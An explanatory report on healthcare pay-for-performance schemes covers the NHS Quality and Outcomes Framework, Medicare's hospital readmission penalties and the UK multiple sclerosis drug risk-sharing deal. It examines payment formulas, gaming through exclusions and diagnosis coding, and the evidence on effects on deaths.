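A family doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure may prevent a stroke, usually years later, but nobody will ever know which patients would otherwise have had one. Since April 2004 the National Health Service (NHS) has therefore used the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) to pay family doctors, or GPs, for things their computers can record within a year. The money goes to the practice, which is usually a small business that several GPs own.

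The first version of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) had 146 indicators covering ten chronic diseases, the organisation of the practice and patients' experience. A practice could earn up to 1,050 points. According to the University of York's *Incentives paid to general practitioners to improve health care have little impact* (2016), QOF raised GPs' income by up to 25% and cost £5.86 billion in its first seven years. Roland and Campbell (2014), in *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*, explain that the designers partly intended QOF as a substantial pay rise. That made the participation constraint easy to meet. Joining is voluntary, but QOF still covered 98.3% of English practices in 2025–26, according to NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026).

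### From the patient list to the payment

Most indicators are percentages with a lower and an upper threshold. A practice earns nothing up to the lower threshold and full points from the upper one. In between, NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the formula

points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available.

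The main indicator for high blood pressure is worth 38 points, with thresholds of 40% and 85%. It covers diagnosed patients who are under 80 and not moderately or severely frail. A patient counts as a success if their last reading in the year to 31 March was 140/90 or lower, or the equivalent for a reading taken at home.

At the national rate, a practice with 10,000 patients has about 1,580 with a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Suppose 280 of them are too old or too frail for this indicator, which leaves 1,300, and 900 of those have a latest reading within the target. The practice then removes 100 of the other 400 from the count, perhaps because they already take the highest dose they can tolerate or ignored two invitations. Its achievement is now 900 out of 1,200, or 75%, which earns 29.6 points.

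A point is worth £227.95 in 2026/27, according to Pulse's *Global sum increases by 5.4% for GP practices in 2026/27* (2026). The practice therefore receives £6,737 if it is of average size and has an average share of patients with the condition. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| What the practice does | Achievement | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes nobody | 900 of 1,300 (69.2%) | 24.7 | £5,627 |
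| Excludes 100 uncontrolled patients | 900 of 1,200 (75.0%) | 29.6 | £6,737 |
| Brings 100 more patients within the target | 1,000 of 1,300 (76.9%) | 31.2 | £7,107 |

The practice earns an extra £1,110 by excluding 100 patients and would earn £1,481 by treating them successfully, which takes far more work. The gap narrows as a practice improves. Excluding a patient earns about half as much as treating one at 50% achievement, and about four-fifths as much at 80%.

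The NHS called this right to exclude patients "exception reporting" until April 2019, when it changed the name to "personalised care adjustment" and tightened the rules for recording exclusions.

### What the points pay for

In 2026/27, 211 of the 582 available points depend on a measurement of the patient's blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. The other 371 depend on what the practice did, such as prescribing a drug, carrying out a review or giving a vaccine. No indicator pays for fewer strokes, heart attacks or deaths. Practices can earn 25 points for recording whether patients with certain conditions smoke and 12 for offering smokers help, but none for getting them to quit.

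Some of these activities are much more likely to improve health than others. Anticoagulant drugs prevent about two-thirds of the strokes caused by atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), so a prescription is fairly good evidence that a patient will benefit. Recording that a patient smokes helps only if the doctor then offers support, the patient accepts it and the attempt to quit succeeds. The blood pressure target falls somewhere between the two. Its cut-off is crude, because a practice gets credit for lowering a patient's upper number from 142 to 138 but not from 180 to 145, although the second patient has probably gained more.

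The payments on offer did not correct for these differences. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments in the 2004 and 2006 versions with published estimates of the benefit from 28 indicators, measured in lives saved and years of healthy life, and found no relationship between the two.

Paying for strokes avoided would be difficult, however. NHS England cites an estimate that adequate treatment of atrial fibrillation would prevent around 7,000 strokes a year in England. That is little more than one a year for each of some 6,100 practices, which is too few to distinguish a careful practice from a lucky one, so prescriptions are better evidence of what the doctor did.

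NHS England counts results at the end of the financial year, on 31 March, and looks back over a period that varies by indicator but is often 12 months. Practices receive payments during the year based on the previous year's results and settle the difference afterwards. The drawback of this schedule is that the NHS pays before anyone can know whether patients' health has benefited.

### Higher scores and unpaid care

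*Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran and colleagues, 2006) analysed the first year's data from 8,105 English practices. The median practice met the indicators for 83.4% of the patients it counted as eligible. This score was high, but care had already been improving before 2004.

Campbell and colleagues (2009) tried to separate the two in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, they examined medical records from 42 representative practices in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. Between 2003 and 2005, care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease did not. After 2005, improvement slowed for all three conditions. For asthma and diabetes it was no faster than before the scheme, and for heart disease it was slower. One likely reason for the slowdown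 is that a practice earns nothing more once it passes the upper threshold.

Patients also reported seeing their usual doctor less often once the scheme began, and this continuity of care had not recovered by 2007. The 2004 contract changed other things about general practice too, so QOF may not have been the cause. Campbell and colleagues also had only two measurements on each side of the change. In a later review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) required at least three on each side for a study to be included in their quantitative analysis.

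Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that doctors will neglect care that earns no points. Doran and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, using records from 148 practices and 653,500 patients. They projected the 2000–03 trends forward for 23 activities that QOF paid for and 19 that it didn't, then compared the projections with what happened.

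In the first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 paid activities. It then levelled off, and by the third year 14 were still above their projected level. The unpaid activities kept to their earlier trend at first, but by the third year they had fallen significantly below it. This fits the prediction, though the effect was small. Unpaid care was still better in 2007 than in 2001, and some slowdown might have happened anyway, since gains must shrink as an activity nears 100%. Roland and Campbell add that GPs increasingly saw the money as a distraction from what the patient had come to discuss.

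### Two readings of exception reporting

Without exclusions, a GP would lose money by respecting a patient's refusal of treatment, or by deciding that a dying patient doesn't need a cholesterol test. Some GPs might press unsuitable treatment on patients to protect their income. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* describes exception reporting as an important way to avoid penalising doctors for things they can't control.

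The first year's figures mostly support this reading. Doran and colleagues found in 2006 that the median practice excluded only 6% of patients. Exclusions also seem to have helped practices in poor areas, whose patients may be harder to reach or treat. *Differences in the quality of primary medical care for CVD and diabetes* reports that in Scotland in 2004/05, scores showed no consistent gap between rich and poor areas after allowing for exclusions. Scores adjusted this way are fairer to the practices, but they can hide that fewer patients in poor areas received the care.

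There is also evidence of gaming, but it is inconclusive. In the 2006 study, the exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's score, and 1% of practices excluded more than 15% of their patients. However, excluding unsuccessful cases raises a score whether or not the doctor had a good reason, and some practices have more patients who are unsuitable for treatment.

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) provide stronger evidence in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, where they found suspicious differences in exclusion rates within practices as well as between them. Differences within a practice are harder to explain by its location or the general health of its patients. They also found signs that practices had adjusted how many people they reported as having a disease. A practice can raise its percentage by leaving a difficult patient off the register, or by finding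 more mild cases that are easy to control. But finding mild cases may be good medicine, so a longer register does not prove cheating.

*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports that practices were slightly more likely to exclude older patients, poorer patients and those with several illnesses. Excluded patients were also more likely to die in the following year. This is to be expected on either reading, because very ill people are often unsuitable for routine treatment and are also the hardest to bring within a target.

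The current rules are meant to limit abuse of exclusions. A doctor has to consider each patient individually and record a reason for any exclusion. For most indicators, a practice can exclude a patient for not responding only after sending two personal invitations at least seven days apart. A patient who meets the target counts as a success even if the practice has recorded an exclusion. For 2026/27, NHS England took moderately and severely frail patients out of the main blood pressure indicators, so GPs no longer need to exclude them one by one.

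Exclusion rates still varied widely in 2025–26, from 1.8% for the smoking indicators to 28.5% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. A practice earns full payment on the COPD indicator when it has reviewed 90% of the patients who remain after exclusions, so a practice that excluded 28.5% could earn every point after reviewing only about 64% of the patients to whom the indicator applied. The 2019 reform was supposed to show why practices exclude patients, but NHS England says its payment system can't break the published figures down by reason.

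### No clear fall in deaths

Ryan, Krinsky, Kontopantelis and a fourth co-author (2016), in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality*, looked for an effect on deaths, the outcome that mattered most. They compared the UK with a "synthetic UK", a weighted average of countries that had no such scheme and whose death rates had resembled the UK's before 2004. Thomas (2016) reports in *Incentives paid to UK doctors to improve health care have little impact* that they drew on 27 high-income countries.

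After 2004, deaths from the chronic diseases that QOF targeted fell more in the UK than in the synthetic UK, by 3.7 per 100,000 people. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.2 fewer deaths to 0.8 more, so the difference could have been chance. Thomas writes that the scheme "failed to save additional lives", which is stronger than the evidence allows. In a country of about 62 million people, 3.7 per 100,000 would be roughly 2,300 fewer deaths a year. The study makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it could not rule out a benefit of that size or larger.

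*Can performance pay in primary care reduce mortality* (2015), a University of Manchester comparison of practices within the UK, similarly reports that higher QOF scores were not associated with lower death rates for the main conditions the scheme covered. But many practices score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to detect the effect of a better score. In 2025–26, about 76% of English practices earned more than 90% of the available points.

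Ryan and colleagues suggested that the fault might lie in QOF's design or in using financial incentives to improve a population's health at all. According to Pulse, they also thought that better primary care might have only a slight effect on death rates. A longer follow-up could capture more of the benefit of controlling blood pressure, but would make it harder to separate QOF's effect from those of other changes over the same period.

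### What happened when payments stopped

In 2014 the NHS stopped paying for some indicators in England. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 indicators that lost their payments and 6 that kept them, from 2010 to 2017, in 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients.

Recorded performance fell in the first year on all 12, while the other 6 barely changed. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62 percentage points. Thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 11.

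Advice appears in a patient's record only if someone types it in, so GPs may have kept giving much of it without recording it. If so, the NHS had been paying partly for record-keeping. The fall in testing is better evidence that care itself changed, because laboratory results enter the record automatically. The cholesterol figure is harder to interpret, since a patient without a recent test also counts as missing the target.

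Practices in Tower Hamlets, in east London, responded much less when they left QOF without losing money. Local health officials let them switch to a scheme that promoted more holistic care, and 29 of 36 did. In *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) compared results for 2016/17 and 2017/18 and found a small but statistically significant reduction. This suggests that GPs don't simply abandon this work once it stops earning points, though these practices had chosen to leave and one year is a short test.

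### The scheme in England since 2025

QOF now operates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland. In April 2025, NHS England retired 32 indicators worth 212 points, or about £298 million, including payment for keeping a register of cancer patients. It had suspended these indicators for a year while protecting practices' income. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2025/26* reports that 71 of the points were removed, with most of the money going into practices' basic funding, and the other 141 went to nine indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke. The main blood pressure indicator rose from 14 points to 38, according to the BMA's *GP contract changes England 2025/26*. NHS England also raised the upper thresholds for these nine indicators, so practices have to reach more patients to earn full points.

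The 2026/27 contract added 18 points for obesity care, at a cost of about £25 million. Five are for referring patients to weight management programmes and 13 are for discussing treatment and offering approved drugs, so none of the points depend on patients losing weight. According to the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), NHS England imposed that year's changes after the union rejected the contract offer.

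At the same price per point, paying every practice for all 582 points would cost roughly £800 million, about 6% of the £13.9 billion total in NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27*.

NHS England also changed the reward for childhood vaccination so that a practice below the payment threshold can earn points for improving on its own two-year average. Under the ordinary thresholds, payment for a toddler's first measles, mumps and rubella vaccine starts at 86%, so a practice that raised its rate from 50% to 60% would earn nothing. That rise would now be worth 5 of the 18 points, or about £1,140. A practice that went from 90% to 96% would gain 10.8 points for a smaller improvement, because NHS England still wants practices to reach the level needed for herd immunity.

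## Penalties for hospital readmissions in the United States

Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, cuts its payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often within 30 days of discharge. These cuts, made under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, depend on what happens to patients after they leave, whereas British GPs earn most of their points for what they do or measure.

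Medicare pays hospitals a set sum for each admission, so a patient who went home too early and had to return used to bring in a second payment. In March 2010 Congress created a programme to penalise hospitals for readmissions, and the penalties began in October 2012. They first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hip and knee replacements and the lung condition COPD followed in 2014, and coronary bypass surgery in 2016. The maximum penalty rose from 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatients to 3%.

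Most hospitals are penalized, but few penalties are large. *Mandated report* (2018), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projected that 81% of hospitals would be penalized in the 2018 financial year. The average penalty was $217,000, and the total of $556 million was 0.3% of Medicare's payments to hospitals.

### How Medicare calculates a penalty

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the programme counts readmissions to any acute care hospital for any reason, except for some planned ones. For each condition, CMS divides the hospital's predicted readmission rate by the rate it would expect for patients of the same age with the same illnesses. CMS treats a ratio above 1 as excess readmissions.

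MedPAC gives the example of a hospital with 100 admissions for a condition, each paid at $10,000. CMS expects 20 readmissions and the hospital has 24. CMS blends the hospital's figure with the national average, because a few unlucky cases could distort a small hospital's record. In this example the blended figure is 22, so the ratio of adjusted to expected readmissions is 22/20, or 1.1.

The penalty for each condition is roughly

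max(0, *r* − 1) × *b*,

where *r* is the ratio and *b* is what Medicare pays the hospital for that condition in a year. This is a simplified version of the formula that Gupta (2021) sets out in the appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*. The table takes MedPAC's example as heart failure and adds two conditions with invented figures.

| Condition | Yearly payments | Ratio | Penalty |
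|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | $1,000,000 | 1.10 | $100,000 |
| Heart attack | $500,000 | 1.04 | $20,000 |
| Pneumonia | $1,200,000 | 0.90 | nothing |

If Medicare pays this hospital $20 million a year for all its inpatients, the $120,000 penalty is 0.6% of that, well below the cap. The hospital gets no credit for its good record on pneumonia, though that credit would have cancelled the whole penalty.

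The two excess heart failure readmissions cost Medicare about $20,000. The penalty is five times as large because the formula applies the 10% excess to the payments for all 100 patients, not just the 20 CMS expected to be readmitted. This multiplier is larger for procedures with fewer readmissions, and is 25 for hip and knee replacements, which have a readmission rate of about 4%.

Suppose the hospital now avoids one heart failure readmission a year. The blended figure falls to 21.5 and the penalty to $75,000. The hospital saves $25,000 but loses the roughly $10,000 that Medicare would have paid for the readmission.

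A hospital that improves has to wait for the saving, however. Discharges between July 2013 and June 2016 determined the penalties for the year that began in October 2017, so a hospital that fixed its discharge process in July 2015 still had two bad years in the calculation. Using three years of discharges reduces the effect of luck, but it can also penalise hospitals for how they performed years earlier. The first penalties were based on discharges from July 2008 to June 2011, and more than half of that period predated the law.

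Since October 2018, CMS has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of poor patients. Hospitals serving poor areas had tended to have more readmissions, and the adjustment for illness did not fully account for the difference.

### Why 30 days

The 30-day window predates the penalties. CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates in 2009, and the programme uses 30-day measures endorsed by the National Quality Forum, which reviews measures of healthcare quality. The window's length is a compromise, because a longer one would include more of the harm from poor care but also more events that hospitals can't control.

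Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, cite research suggesting that the readmission window is too long. Hospitals have most influence over readmissions in the first seven days, while later ones depend more on the patient's behaviour and on other doctors. But about two-thirds of readmissions within the window occur after day seven. A seven-day window would better measure the hospital's own work, but would give it less reason to arrange follow-up care, which the programme aims to encourage.

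Any sharp cut-off also creates odd incentives. A hospital gains by delaying a borderline readmission from day 30, when it counts in full, to day 31, when it doesn't count. After a patient's first readmission, further readmissions within the 30 days add nothing to the penalty. A patient who dies at home on day ten without returning counts the same as one who recovers.

A hospital pays the penalty even if its patients are readmitted elsewhere, so sending them to another hospital shouldn't help it. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, which uses Californian data, nevertheless reports that readmissions to a different hospital have become more common, and suggests that hospitals may be discouraging patients from coming back.

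A hospital can more easily avoid a penalty by treating a returning patient without admitting them. The emergency department can send the patient home, or doctors can keep them for an observation stay, during which the patient may occupy a hospital bed overnight but is formally an outpatient. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the readmission measure still excludes both kinds of visit.

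### Patients who came back without being readmitted

MedPAC's figures show how much this exclusion matters. The table gives the change from 2010 to 2016 in the percentage of patients who returned within 30 days, adjusted for how ill they were.

| Type of return | Conditions with penalties | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | −2.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Readmission or observation stay | −1.7 points | −1.5 points |
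| Any return, including emergency visits | +0.3 points | +0.7 points |

Patients were thus slightly more likely than before to return to the hospital, but less likely to be readmitted. *Hospital Revisits Within 30 Days After Discharge for Medical Conditions* (2019) found the same pattern between 2012 and 2015 for the three original conditions.

MedPAC doesn't think hospitals were using observation stays and emergency visits to dodge the penalties, because both grew about as fast for conditions without penalties and for people who hadn't recently been in hospital. A better explanation for much of the growth in observation stays is that in 2010 Medicare's auditors began refusing to pay for short admissions they considered unnecessary.

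*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* counted observation stays both as initial visits and as returns, which halved the apparent fall in readmissions. The fall for penalised conditions was then no longer significantly larger than the fall for other conditions. Part of the measured success therefore depended on what Medicare called an admission, though this doesn't prove that hospitals were avoiding penalties.

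Medicare saves money even when an observation stay replaces a readmission, since the stay costs about a fifth as much. By 2016, Medicare was spending $1.73 billion a year less on readmissions than it would have at the 2010 rate, and about $240 million a year more on observation stays and emergency visits. Some patients may also prefer to avoid another admission if they still get the care they need.

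### How much of the fall was on paper

Readmissions fell even without adjustment for illness. Between 2010 and 2016, the rate went from 19.0% to 15.9% for heart attacks and from 23.6% to 21.4% for heart failure, but only from 16.3% to 15.6% for conditions outside the programme. Zuckerman and co-authors (2016) reached a similar conclusion after studying readmission trends before and after the law. They also found no significant link between a hospital's change in readmissions and its change in observation stays.

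MedPAC at first reported a larger fall in readmissions. It put the 2016 rate for all conditions at 15.0%, but this left out readmissions that happened after the financial year ended. MedPAC later corrected the figure to 15.6% and found that unadjusted rates had barely changed since 2014.

The main dispute is over the adjusted rates. Adjustment is necessary because hospitals with sicker patients will have more readmissions even if their care is good, but CMS judges how sick patients are from the diagnoses hospitals list on their claims. If the hospital in MedPAC's example listed more illnesses for the same heart failure patients, CMS might expect 22 readmissions instead of 20. With 24 actual readmissions, the blended figure would become 23 and the penalty would fall from $100,000 to about $45,000, although care hadn't changed.

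In January 2011, CMS raised the number of secondary diagnoses hospitals could list on a claim from about 9 to 24. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) found that patients' measured severity jumped. The extra diagnoses and the other reforms studied improved predictions of who would be readmitted by only about 1%, which suggests that much of the jump came from better record-keeping.

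In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) examined how the longer form affected earlier results. According to *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions*, the fall in adjusted readmissions for the penalised conditions is 48% smaller after accounting for the longer form.

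Ibrahim and co-authors (2018) used a different method, comparing hospitals in the programme with small rural hospitals that were exempt, and arrived at a larger figure. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that they attributed 63% of the reduction to the way hospitals coded diagnoses.

MedPAC objects that the rural hospitals are a poor comparison. Medicare reimburses their costs, so they had less reason to record every illness, and the auditors did not target their short admissions. At the other hospitals, the audits probably kept milder cases out of inpatient beds, so the patients who remained really were sicker. Admissions per person on Medicare fell by 17% between 2010 and 2016, and the share of patients who went on to hospices and nursing homes rose. For heart attacks, where doctors have little discretion over whom to admit, adjusted and unadjusted readmission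 rates fell at almost the same rate after 2010.

Some of the rise in severity was therefore real, and the 63% is probably too high an estimate of coding's effect. But neither figure measures deliberate gaming. CMS scores hospitals against one another, so a hospital gains only if it records more diagnoses than its rivals. If they all record more, the programme looks more successful but the average hospital saves nothing. Sukul and colleagues found that increases linked to subsidies for electronic records were concentrated in the diagnoses that carried penalties, which is one sign of gaming. Earlier work by Ziedan, however, found no evidence that the recorded characteristics of a hospital's patients changed with its penalty status.

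Rewarding outcomes is supposed to make the payer rely less on how the work looks. Readmissions are hard to hide because the hospital that takes the patient in will bill Medicare. But Medicare uses hospitals' own records to decide whether a returning patient counts as admitted, which condition they had and how ill they were. Hospitals therefore supply part of the evidence used to judge them, as do British medical practices, which can exclude patients from their scores.

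Records can be misleading even when nobody games them. Under new guidance in 2016, hospitals were to classify patients who had both COPD and a lung infection under COPD. The next year, hospitals recorded 50,000 fewer pneumonia cases and 71,000 more COPD cases. The death rate appeared to rise for both conditions, but the rate for the two groups combined fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.9%. The reclassified patients were probably healthier than the average pneumonia patient but sicker than the average COPD patient, so moving them made both groups look worse.

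### Whether the penalties caused the rest

Gupta compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalty incentives and concluded that their responses to the penalties explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. Hospitals achieved about half of that reduction by improving care and the rest by being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Some of the patients they turned away may not have needed a bed, but a payer who wants better care is still paying partly for a change in admission decisions.

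Ziedan and Kaestner argue that most earlier studies can't isolate the effect of the penalties. They instead use the threshold where penalties begin. Below it a hospital pays nothing, and above it the penalty grows with each excess readmission. If hospitals respond to the penalties, their later readmission rates, plotted against their earlier excess readmissions, should change slope at the threshold. Ziedan and Kaestner found little effect.

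They suggest that hospitals may not know how to reduce readmissions. It is hard to predict which patients will return, and reviews have found no single measure that reliably prevents it. The programme penalised more than half of hospitals in each of its first five years, so many may have come to see the penalty as a regular cost. This method is most informative about hospitals near the penalty threshold, so it could miss a broader effect if the threat of penalties led every hospital to take more care.

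Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that among 2,823 hospitals, those with stronger incentives cut excess readmissions more between 2016 and 2019, while excess readmissions rose at those with no incentive. This supports Gupta, although part of the pattern may be chance, because an unusually good or bad record tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

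### Deaths after discharge

Some patients may die if hospitals turn them away when they need a bed. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) looked for evidence of this in 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. The study divided the decade into four periods: two before the programme was announced, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. It then checked whether deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster after the announcement than before it.

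For heart failure, the death rate had been rising by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by 0.52 once the penalties began. The last increase was 0.25 points above the earlier trend, or about one extra death per 400 patients discharged. For pneumonia, the increase once the penalties began was 0.40 points above the earlier trend, or one extra death per 250 patients. For heart attacks, deaths fell relative to the earlier trend after the announcement and did not change significantly once the penalties began.

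MedPAC found that adjusted death rates fell between 2010 and 2016 for all the conditions with penalties. Hospitals that reduced heart failure readmissions more also tended to reduce deaths slightly more, although the correlation was only 0.066. Gupta found that the penalties reduced deaths among heart attack patients, which is compatible with Wadhera and colleagues' results. The studies disagree about heart failure and pneumonia.

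Much of the difference between Wadhera and colleagues' findings and MedPAC's comes from when they start counting deaths. Wadhera and colleagues' main measure starts at discharge, while MedPAC also includes deaths in hospital. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients die in hospital and 76 of the other 950 die within 30 days of leaving, a rate of 8.0% after discharge. If three of the 50 are instead discharged to a hospice and die there within 30 days, the rate after discharge rises to 8.3%, even though the same 126 people have died. That increase is about as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues found for heart failure.

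There is good evidence of such a shift. In another study of heart failure patients, hospice use doubled between 2010 and 2014, and the rise in 30-day deaths was not statistically significant when hospice patients were excluded. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* found that before the programme, pneumonia deaths in hospital were already falling and deaths after discharge were already rising. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly after the programme. Wadhera and colleagues also counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, wherever they happened, and found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions.

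The extra deaths were mainly among people who had not been readmitted. Hospitals turning away patients in danger could explain this, but so could patients choosing to die at home or in a hospice. UT Southwestern's *Study challenges concerns over hospital readmission reduction practices* (2020) reports no increase in the risk of death among heart failure patients who returned for observation or emergency care, which makes the first explanation less likely.

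MedPAC adjusts for illness using the same diagnoses that made readmissions appear to fall faster, which weakens its result. Without adjustment, the heart failure death rate rose until about 2015, then returned to its 2011 level by 2017. The comparison between hospitals is less affected by national changes in coding, but a well-run hospital might reduce both readmissions and deaths for reasons unrelated to the penalties.

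The 45-day result makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Either way, the programme gives hospitals a strong reason to prevent readmissions and no direct reason to prevent deaths. Medicare has a separate scheme that rewards low death rates, but less strongly. In 2019, MedPAC recommended replacing Medicare's hospital quality schemes with a single one that would give readmissions and deaths equal weight.

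### New rules in 2026

The separate schemes remain. In July 2026, CMS added sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the readmissions programme. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) says the new measure will count towards penalties in the 2030 financial year, after hospitals have received two years of confidential reports showing how it would affect their payments.

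The same rule shortens the period over which CMS measures deaths for its other quality programs from three years to two, so that the results reflect more recent care. A shorter period normally means fewer cases, which makes the scores depend more on chance. CMS is also adding patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare that now covers more than half of beneficiaries, and this should make up for at least some of the lost cases.

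## Drug and care contracts that pay by patient outcome

A health service often has to buy a new drug before anyone knows how much good it will do over a patient's lifetime. Some contracts therefore tie the drug's price to what happens to the patients who take it. In 2002, the UK's Department of Health agreed an early and ambitious contract of this kind for four multiple sclerosis drugs, with plans to follow patients for ten years.

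### The multiple sclerosis agreement

Multiple sclerosis damages the brain and spinal cord. People with the relapsing-remitting form have attacks and then recover, often incompletely, so disability tends to build up over many years. Trials had shown that three brands of interferon beta and a fourth drug, glatiramer acetate, reduced the number of attacks. It was much less clear how much long-term disability they would prevent, and they cost the NHS about £8,000 a year, according to Fierce Pharma's *What if NICE's risk-sharing deals don't work?*

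NICE, which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost, decided these drugs were not. According to Straight Statistics' *Desperate Hubris*, the Department negotiated its deal after an outcry. The NHS would pay for the drugs, but the manufacturers would have to accept less if patients did worse than predicted.

The target was a cost of £36,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A QALY is a year in full health or the equivalent in a longer period of worse health. Suppose a drug costs £72,000 over the whole period and should add two QALYs, which meets the target. If it adds only 1.5, the price has to fall by a quarter, to £54,000. The Pharma Letter's *UK Department of Health's 'money back' deal for MS drugs questioned* mentions drugs proving 20% more or less effective than claimed, which was apparently the threshold for changing a price.

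Unlike bankers with deferred bonuses, these companies received their money from the start, so for years the NHS bore the risk of overpaying.

### Predicting what would have happened without the drugs

Doctors measured disability on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from multiple sclerosis). Some steps on the scale can matter much more to a patient than others, so the analysts converted the scores into estimates of quality of life. The scale depends heavily on walking, and a patient at 6 needs a stick or similar support to walk about 100 metres. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* criticises the scheme for collecting nothing on cognition, although patients thought their cognition was better on the drugs.

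The scheme offered treatment to everyone who met the clinical criteria, so it had no untreated British patients for comparison. The analysts used records of untreated patients in London, Ontario, from decades earlier to predict how the British patients would have fared without treatment. They then reduced the predicted rate of worsening by the effect each drug had shown in its trials. If a drug had slowed worsening by 30%, for example, they multiplied the untreated rate by 0.7.

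The "deviation score" expressed any shortfall as a percentage of the drugs' expected benefit. Suppose patients would lose 0.10 of a unit of quality of life without treatment and are predicted to lose 0.06 with it. An actual loss of 0.06 gives a score of 0%, and a loss of 0.10 gives 100%, because the drugs appear to have had no effect.

### Three answers after two years

*Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009) gives the first results. The table restates the paper's deviation scores in terms of the invented example above.

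| Method of analysis | Deviation score | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 113% | 0.105 |
| Missing second-year scores estimated from first-year progression | 156% | 0.122 |
| Baseline scores left as doctors recorded them | −72% | 0.031 |

In the main analysis, treated patients did slightly worse than the untreated Canadians, but in the last row they did much better than the companies had promised. The results lie far outside a 20% margin on opposite sides, so the choice of method would have determined whether a deep price cut was justified.

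The difference came from a "no improvement" rule. The Ontario records didn't allow for patients getting better, so the analysts adjusted the British scores to match. Suppose a patient joins soon after an attack with a score of 4, recovers to 3 after a year and is at 3.5 after two years. The raw scores show an improvement of half a point. If the rule treats the first score as a temporary peak and lowers it to 3, the same patient has got worse by half a point. Patients often start treatment after a bad spell, so the rule can greatly affect two-year results.

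Many scores were also missing. *Desperate Hubris* reports that only 1,479 of the 3,686 patients in the main analysis (40%) had a valid score for the second year. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* uses a looser test, whether annual review data were available, and reports that they were for 88.0% of patients who had been in the scheme for at least one year, 78.5% after two years and 71.8% after three. These gaps make the drugs look better than they are if patients who are doing badly are more likely to miss appointments, and worse if patients who feel well stop coming.

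### Who decided what the results meant

Boggild and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were cost-effective, and the scheme continued without price cuts. In June 2010, researchers writing in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, called the scheme "a costly failure" and said it should stop. Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme 'a costly failure'* reports their estimate that the NHS could have saved around £250 million if the scheme had been assessed after two years. That is five years of the scheme's entire cost, at about £50 million a year. The saving would be that large only if the NHS had stopped paying for the drugs altogether, but the agreement provided for a lower price.

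Their complaint about delay is stronger. The first analysis appeared seven years after the scheme began, and between two and five years after the data became available, depending on when patients had joined. Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5* reports that Christopher McCabe of Leeds University and co-authors, in another *BMJ* paper, blamed the delay on the choice of the MS Trust to run the scheme day to day. The MS Trust, a charity, had campaigned for NHS funding of the drugs and appealed against NICE's ruling. The local health bodies that paid for treatment were not represented on the scientific advisory group.

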